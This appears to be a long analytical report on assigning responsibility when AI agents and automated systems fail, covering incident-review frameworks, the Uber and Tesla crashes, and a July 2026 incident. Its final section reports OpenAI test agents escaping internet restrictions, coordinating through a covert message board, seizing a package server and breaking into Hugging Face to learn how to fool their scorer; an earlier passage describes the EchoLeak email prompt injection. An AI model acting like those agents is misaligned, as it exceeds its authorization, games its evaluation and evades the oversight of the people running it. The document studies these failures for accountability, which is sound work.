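Passing the substitution test is a reason for leniency toward a human, but in an agent it can indicate a more serious problem. A model that picked the production store in every run would pass, because every copy would do the same, yet it would be far more dangerous than a model that rarely picked it. Comparing an agent with copies of itself can show whether an action was rare or a regular tendency, but not whether the tendency is acceptable. For that, the investigator needs another comparison, such as a different model or a competent employee.

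If no sensible person would have considered an agent's action, an investigator learns little about why the agent took it by asking how many people would have done the same. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that people can predict their colleagues reasonably well, but that agents pursue goals in ways no colleague would. His example is the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. If a teammate exploited unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and finish a job, others would call this unreasonable.

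Investigators can still use Marx's categories to sort an agent's failures if they define the categories by the agent's behaviour in the record and in repeated runs. Human error corresponds to a rare random failure, such as the wrong choice in 5% of runs after a clear instruction. At-risk behaviour corresponds to a regular shortcut, such as guessing which store the operator meant instead of asking. The remedy for a regular shortcut is to change the instructions, the tools or the model.

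Recklessness is harder to apply to an agent because it depends on awareness. A workable counterpart has three signs: the agent's context contained a clear warning or prohibition, a safer action was available, and the agent went ahead anyway. Suppose the agent had written "this store holds live customer records and there is no undo" and then requested the deletion. An investigator could classify this as the counterpart of recklessness without deciding whether the agent was conscious. If the agent does the same thing in many reruns, every copy of the model shares the tendency, and the problem extends beyond one company's lost records.

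This definition depends partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its choice. It could also miss dangerous cases, because an agent that never mentions the risk would look merely careless. Prohibitions in the agent's instructions are firmer evidence, because reviewers can confirm from the log that they were there.

For AI agents, the response to recklessness changes more than the definition does. A sanction is meant to express disapproval and to deter the person and others. A company can withdraw an agent's permissions or stop using the model, but it would also take a faulty valve out of service. The danger alone justifies that response. Finding the counterpart of recklessness in an agent therefore gives the company a reason to act faster and more widely, but not because the agent deserves it.

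The people around the agent can still be reckless in the ordinary sense. If the deployer's managers had seen the 40% figure and still connected the agent to a tool with no undo function, Marx's third category would fit them better than it fits the agent.

### The framework of Ezell and colleagues

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) offer an alternative to sorting agents by culpability. They adapt methods that aviation investigators use to trace a pilot's error back to supervision and company policy. The last event before the harm is usually what they call a cognitive error, which they treat as a result of how developers built the system and of the situation in which it ran.

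| Category | What it covers | Questions about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing instructions (system prompt), and the harness | Did training reward finishing a task more than asking about it? Did the standing instructions say what to do when a request was unclear? |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | Why did the instruction name no store? Why did the agent have a tool that could delete everything? Why were there test records in both stores? |
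| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | Did the agent look at both stores? Did it realise that one held customer records? Did it consider asking? Did it send the command it had planned? |

Ezell and colleagues stress that a cognitive error is an observable flaw in an agent's output or behaviour and implies no human-like mental state. Locating the flaw can still narrow down the possible fixes. If the agent never listed the contents of the production store, it needs better information before it acts. If it listed them and saw the customer records, it needs a different fix, such as a rule to ask before any large deletion.

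System factors can be hard to identify, even for the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. The company said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have made the model more flattering. An outside investigator without a list of those changes would have had little chance of finding this explanation.

Missing information can also limit judgements about conduct, as it did with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. By the definitions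 above, the first would resemble an honest mistake and the second recklessness.

To settle such questions, Ezell and colleagues want three kinds of information: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools. They distinguish what belongs in every incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
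|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The relevant parts, with private data removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, including its written reasoning, with times |
| System | The exact version, and settings such as the random seed | Training details, a record of changes between versions, and secure access for reconstructing the incident |
| Tools | Names, versions and what each tool allows | Attempted actions, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

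Logs are difficult to keep for long because they can contain sensitive data. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If a company discovered a deletion two months later, the developer might no longer have its copy of the log. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent handles risky tasks, such as financial decisions or purchases.

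The framework fits agents better than Marx's categories do, but it barely covers the reviewer. The aviation scheme it draws on has a level for unsafe supervision, but Ezell and colleagues' lists have no such category, and the records they ask for do not include what the reviewer saw on the screen. An investigator who followed the lists exactly would learn a lot about the agent's choice but almost nothing about the approval. The company would need to combine the framework with a method such as CAST, which examines every controller.

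### The state of practice in 2026

Most AI incidents never receive this kind of analysis. In a July 2026 review, Sidhu and colleagues found that regulators and independent groups disagree about what an AI incident is and what a report should contain. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within two days if they severely disrupt critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies and 15 days otherwise. It does not cover near misses. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It includes one kind of event that need not have caused harm: a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe.

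Aviation's reporting rules cover hazards as well as accidents, but AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses. In the deletion example, reviewers stop about 27% of the agent's wrong requests. Each refusal is evidence, before any harm is done, that the agent picks the wrong store. If reviewers click "refuse" without reporting the error, the company learns nothing from it.

People's willingness to speak up matters even where software does the monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Four (Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI) clearly described a way for staff to escalate concerns or report wrongdoing, two were ambiguous, and five didn't mention one. These counts cover only public documents, so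 some companies may have internal channels that they don't describe. An internal channel has limited value if staff don't trust it, and a published description can't show whether they do.

### Whether blamelessness protects managers

Critics of blameless review worry that if a report never names anyone at fault, the managers who connected a powerful agent to a tool without an undo function escape blame along with the reviewer. Those managers may even have decided that the review should be blameless.

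Aviation law addresses part of this by protecting individuals and holding organisations to account separately. Companies must consult staff representatives before adopting their internal just-culture rules. The preamble to the regulation from the European Parliament and Council calls for penalties against anyone who retaliates against a person who reports, and against organisations that fail to analyse reports or act on the safety problems they detect. A management team that received ten reports about unread approvals and did nothing would therefore be more exposed to penalties than if nobody had reported them.

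When a software company writes its own post-mortems, usually no regulator reads them. Ezell and colleagues point out that when developers keep incident records to themselves, outsiders can't analyse them or hold the developer accountable, and that developers have little incentive to share what they find. In that setting the critics are largely right, because a blameless report protects managers unless someone with authority over them reads it and checks that the repairs happen.

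Abandoning blamelessness wouldn't solve this, because people tend to blame individuals at the front line. Lea and colleagues note that most recommendations after serious healthcare incidents try to change staff behaviour, through reminders, rewritten policies and retraining, rather than the design of equipment and systems. A company could punish the reviewer, announce that it had dealt with the matter, and leave the tool unchanged. Blaming the agent would serve the same purpose and be even easier.

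A better remedy is to apply the same standard to managers as to everyone else. An investigator can ask what the managers knew about the reviewers' miss rate, whether anyone had warned them, and what a comparable company would have done. If they had never measured the miss rate and had no reason to suspect it was high, coaching and a new procedure may be enough. If they had seen the figures and kept the tool because adding an undo function would have delayed the launch, they knowingly accepted a serious risk to other people's data, and a just culture would allow the company's board to sanction them.

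## How much falls on the human nearest the failure, in ethics and in law

The reviewer in the deletion example is an easy target for blame because they were the last person who could have saved the records. One well-known argument is that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Another is that people blame the nearest human anyway, even if that human had little control.

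### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the first argument in three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently.
2. Nobody has enough knowledge of, or control over, what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the machine does.

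One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted this. Matthias thinks that society won't give up such machines and that the responsibility gap will therefore widen.

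The first step requires too much foresight. A driver who speeds past a school can't know which child will step into the road, but is still responsible for hitting one, because the driver knew the kind of risk. Matthias mentions in a footnote that manufacturers can predict a machine's errors statistically, and dismisses this because a statistic is no guarantee against an individual error. But people can be to blame for taking a known risk without knowing when it will cause harm. Managers who had seen that the agent picks the production store in 40% of runs after an ambiguous instruction couldn't have predicted which run would destroy the records, but they would have known enough to add an undo function.

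The second step conflates control over a machine's choices with control over what those choices affect. Matthias accurately describes how people lose the first kind. Programmers once wrote every line of a machine's behaviour, then began to train neural networks whose stored information they can't read, and finally released agents that act out of their sight. But people can still control what an agent's choices affect, by limiting its permissions or requiring a delay before a deletion. Many of today's agents also differ from the lift in that their developer fixes the model before release, and its behaviour varies because of sampling and the text it receives. A developer can therefore run the same model thousands of times and measure how often it goes wrong.

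Even if the first two steps were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because someone may be to blame for an earlier decision to sell or use the machine. Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of its dangers, but calls this "a different point", though it may be the one that matters for the executive. Matthias could answer that selling the machine isn't wrong if society needs it and no safer one exists. That answer works only if the seller and the user took the available precautions.

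The gap remains only where everybody took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. In an example from Matthias that involves no machine learning, a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a long signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. If an agent's error is like this, the injured party still needs compensation, but the law can provide it without finding anyone to blame. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

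### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had only limited control can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level and had to judge it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed it mainly on human error.

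Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Elish adds that people who mostly watch an automated system lose the skill and attention they need to take over when it suddenly stops working.

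Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine from the 1980s that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Newspapers blamed the computer. They reported the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians had also had no warning except patients' complaints of pain. Elish infers that moral crumple zones form mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident and when the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

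These cases show that the pattern exists, but a few selected accidents can't show how common it is. Elish argues that attention to the operators' mistakes hides the decisions of designers, managers and regulators, but doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes. By this standard, the reviewer of the deletion would be in a moral crumple zone if the approval screen didn't show which store the request named. If the screen showed "production" in large letters, most of the complaint would no longer apply.

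### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

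| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car came out of a bend, and an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but held back its brakes for one second |
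| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer away |

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber had removed or weakened several other protections. Its system kept reclassifying Herzberg and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system didn't brake to soften the impact. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 tests, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving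 crash*. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

There was no responsibility gap here. Uber could foresee this kind of accident, because its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered such pedestrians. Its engineers and managers, rather than anything the machine had learned, determined when the car would brake and how many people would watch the road.

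The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the Uber crash better. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but a reader could easily mistake this distinction for a ranking of guilt. The but-for test doesn't support such a ranking. Herzberg would probably have survived if the driver had been attentive, and Volvo's simulations suggest she would probably also have survived if the car's original braking system had been working.

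The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's view that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation, and that better automation makes them more complacent. Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, calls the agency's conclusion highly surprising for that reason. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasises what came before the crash, which he describes as "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that hadn't made safety its top priority.

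Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended further investigation of the driver (Meyer, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*, 2019). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyer argued that with only one employee in the car, a crash was not a matter of "if but when". The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

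Vasquez bore some of the blame. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages while a television show played on another phone. The NTSB found that she had streamed video for the whole trip, had spent nearly a third of it looking down, and had earlier looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Company policy banned phone use. She had enough time to act, unlike the operators in Elish's account, who lacked the information or authority to do so.

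It is harder to say whether her conduct was unusual. The substitution test compares it with what other drivers did in the same job. Cameras in Uber's cars could have shown this, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the recordings. If many drivers used their phones, the conviction punished one person for a common practice that the company had failed to notice. Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family, as Meyer notes, while the driver got a criminal record.

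### The Amazon outages

Amazon blamed its outages on "user error" in the access controls, while a senior employee blamed engineers for leaving the Kiro agent unsupervised and called the outages foreseeable.

If the employee is right, Matthias's argument fails at its second step. Amazon needed to know only that an agent with broad permissions might do something destructive, not that Kiro would delete and re-create an environment on a particular day, and it could have narrowed those permissions. Amazon's own account, that somebody misconfigured an access control, leads to the same conclusion, because the control could have been configured properly.

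The phrase "user error" resembles a moral crumple zone, because it protects a product Amazon sells by blaming an engineer who used it. But no named employee took the blame in public, and whoever set the company's defaults may be responsible for a fault in access controls, rather than the person who started the agent. To choose between these readings, an investigator would need to know who granted the permissions, whether the engineer could have restricted them, and whether other teams worked the same way.

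Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, puts another person close to the next failure. Review is a safeguard if reviewers have the time and information to catch a bad change, but otherwise it mainly adds someone to blame.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments can test the psychological part of Elish's claim. In 2020, before today's AI agents, Edmond Awad and colleagues published studies of cars in which a human and a machine share control. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine, much as Elish would expect.

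More recent results suggest that people don't always blame the human. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI system more than the user when the system itself had chosen to hack bank accounts. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, more than a third of the mock jurors at first assigned some fault to the AI system.

The humans in these recent scenarios gave instructions, whereas a reviewer who only approves an agent's request is closer to the second driver in a shared car. A better test of the moral crumple zone would give participants the deletion example and vary only what the approval screen showed. If participants blamed the reviewer just as much when the screen hid the name of the store, they would be ignoring how little control the reviewer had. If they blamed the reviewer much less, the problem would lie more in the facts that companies and news reports leave out than in people's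 judgement.

### How the law divides fault

Most claims after an accident rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused foreseeable harm. In the deletion example, the reviewer could be negligent, and so could the managers who relied on the reviewer's approval without checking whether it worked.

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each negligent party a percentage of the fault. The jury sets these percentages by judgment, whereas Shapley shares come from a formula. Jurors can consider both how careless a party was and how much it contributed to the harm, and they don't have to explain how they weighed the two.

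Product liability depends more on the product than on its maker's conduct. A product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, its design is unreasonably dangerous, or its warnings are inadequate. In many legal systems, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was careful, although American courts often use a test close to negligence to decide whether a design is defective. In the deletion example, customers could argue that a storage tool is defectively designed if one command destroys a whole store, with no delay or undo function.

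An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose the company's customers in the deletion example can claim $1 million, and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the operator, 30% to the reviewer, 40% to the managers and 20% to the toolmaker. If each party pays only for its own share, the company owes $800,000 for its employees' 80% and the toolmaker owes $200,000. Moving 20 percentage points from the managers to the reviewer wouldn't change either amount.

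An employee's large share of the fault usually affects their reputation, their job and possibly a criminal case more than it affects who pays, as happened in Tempe. A customer who uses a product has no employer to pay their share.

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an employee in law, and its deployer doesn't automatically answer for it the way an employer answers for an employee. Claimants have to show that the deployer was careless, for example in the permissions it granted, or that the product was defective. A juror who thinks the agent made the worst decision has to express that view as a share of the fault for one of the companies or people around it.

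### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami had to divide the blame in an August 2025 case about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

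The facts before trial, as set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), gave both sides something to work with:

| Against the driver | Against Tesla |
|---|---|
| McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding a 45 mph limit that Autopilot applied on such roads | The manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this one |
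| He admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and that watching for stop signs was his job | The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but gave no audible warning of them and didn't use its emergency brakes |
| In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving | Tesla recorded the strikeouts but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot |

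After a strikeout, McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

Causation was the weakest part of the case against Tesla. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, so it was uncertain whether Autopilot was a but-for cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom still sent the main claims to a jury. She reasoned that McGee's carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). On this theory, Autopilot helped cause the inattention that Tesla blamed for the crash.

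Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. One theory of defective design was that drivers could turn Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This theory doesn't depend on predicting what the software would do at a particular junction, because Tesla knew which roads Autopilot was meant for and chose not to confine it to them.

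The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, which left McGee with the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums that Tesla owes, from which the full losses follow:

| | Benavides Leon's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss (Tesla's sum divided by 0.33) | about $59 million | $70 million | about $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
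| Punitive damages against Tesla | – | – | $200 million |
| Tesla's total bill | – | – | $242.6 million |

The percentage applied only to compensation. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, were added to that and made up more than four fifths of the total award. Tesla, with a third of the fault, therefore owes almost twice the full loss. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, McGee wasn't a defendant and had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

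Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against Tesla itself, or about $128 million. A cap of three times the full loss would be about $387 million and would have no effect. Tesla further argued that the Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of compensation awarded against it, which would cut its total bill to about $85 million.

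In February 2026 Bloom refused, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that on 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Business groups also filed a brief supporting Tesla, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

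The verdict only partly fits each of the two arguments. The jurors still assigned most of the fault to the driver, the person nearest the crash, and his own admissions justify a large share. But they also considered what Tesla knew about inattentive drivers and what it let them do, which Elish thinks observers tend to miss.

### When a company says that the AI acted on its own

A company whose agent causes harm could try to use Matthias's argument in court, saying that the agent acted autonomously and that nobody could have predicted what it did. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars part of this defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

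Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so the law doesn't make them liable for everything an AI system does. The deployer in the deletion example couldn't avoid liability by saying that the agent chose the store, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen that choice. This would be difficult to argue if its own tests had shown a 40% error rate. A company that never ran such tests might have a better argument, unless the court decided that a careful company would have run them. The same distinction would apply if a California court had to decide who is responsible for the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026.

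The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, because it doesn't require a claimant to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

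Unpredictability therefore hurts the manufacturer's case more than it helps. The manufacturer still has one defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. A tendency to pick the wrong store in 5% or 40% of runs wouldn't qualify, because ordinary testing would reveal it. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

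However, the directive wouldn't help much after the deletion, because only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if the data weren't used for professional purposes. It would cover a family's photographs but not a company's customer records.

For injuries, the directive treats the human nearest the failure very differently from the Miami verdict. A manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed. If a court applying the directive found Autopilot defective on the facts of *Benavides*, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation despite McGee's carelessness, and would have to seek his share from him under national law.

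## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 under each method

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had told them to do this. But some OpenAI staff had known since May that agents were bypassing their restrictions, and the company restarted its hacking tests four days before the break-in.

### From the first signs to the shutdown

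Most of the public evidence comes from a technical report by OpenAI and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both published on 26 August. The second is by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

The chain began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On 8 May, an agent in training without internet access needed files from the internet to fill in a spreadsheet. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplies agents with software packages. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board.

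| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used the package server to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | OpenAI's responders got an alert and traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped |
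| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the server and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI restarted the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet, set up a new message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the intrusion, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
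| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI got another alert, stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and made it public |
| 23–29 July | – | OpenAI shut down the research models, finding the last active version on 29 July |

Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance when the tests resumed. OpenAI's internal research model had also gone through training while the first board was in use, and its agents soon set up another board.

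OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated through the new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the intrusion. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

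In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) stresses that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer.

### OpenAI's explanation

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI describes the incident as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. It also accepts that its safeguards were too weak and that early signals could have led to a faster response.

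The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93/198 compared with 7/700).

This comparison doesn't show how many agents would have misbehaved if every task had been possible. Agents also work longer on unsolved tasks, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. The group of 198 doesn't exactly match the impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way, but some of those may count as solved because an agent got the flag by another route.

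OpenAI has somewhat better evidence about persistence. It gave agents different amounts of reasoning, and those with more were more likely to use the board. Because OpenAI set the amounts, this resembles an experiment, but the result could be misleading if the amounts varied with the tasks.

OpenAI also reviewed past training runs and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but it got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward. These findings make it hard to accept that the July incident was unexpected. Impossible tasks, persistent models and an unofficial message board had also all been present since May.

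### How the agents reasoned

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face partly to steal answers, but mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their instructions said that they would fail if they used any method except the intended one, and a paper they had read on ExploitGym suggested that an automated scorer would check.

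OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags. An accurate description of the scoring might therefore have removed the main motive for the break-in, though neither investigation tested this. Such a description would also have made cheating easier.

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the intrusion during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in information about the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model made these classifications, and the researchers had no time to check them carefully.

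Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. A search of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

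These findings explain the agents' part in the incident better than OpenAI's explanation does, but the investigation could not have reached a similar finding about managers. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. Safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's response were out of scope. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge considering how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, but stand by their conclusions.

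### The case against OpenAI's managers

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) blame the incident on operational and management decisions. Their article accompanies a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and covers the 64 days from OpenAI's first observations on 26 May to the final shutdown on 29 July. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because a model's outputs result from human decisions, and OpenAI set the goals and the limits. They argue that an inquiry that starts from the model's behaviour risks helping the company defend itself.

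OpenAI's chronology supports much of this. People saw the problem in May, June and early July, and the tests still went ahead on 7 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment of whether OpenAI is keeping its restructuring commitments, also points to staff decisions about how to test and supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume after a partial fix.

However, the article goes too far in saying there is no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled. OpenAI could switch them off, but it had tried and failed to keep them off the internet, even after repairing the server. The article also links the 1,200 agents to the board that staff discovered in June, but Wijk and colleagues counted them on the board that agents created in July. What the on-call staff saw on 27 June is therefore not known to have been on that scale.

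People can reject the word "rogue" and still take the agents' behaviour into account. If the research model turns to hacking when it is given an impossible task, its developer needs to know that. The developer also trained the model, tested it and decided where it could run.

### Which counterfactuals OpenAI tested

OpenAI makes several statements about what would have happened under other conditions, and the evidence for them varies:

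| Statement | What OpenAI did | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Production settings can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure | Ran new tests with the harness and standing instructions from its products | That these settings would have prevented the July break-in |
| Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions | Ran the reviewer on records of some of the agents involved | That flagging the actions would have stopped the agents |
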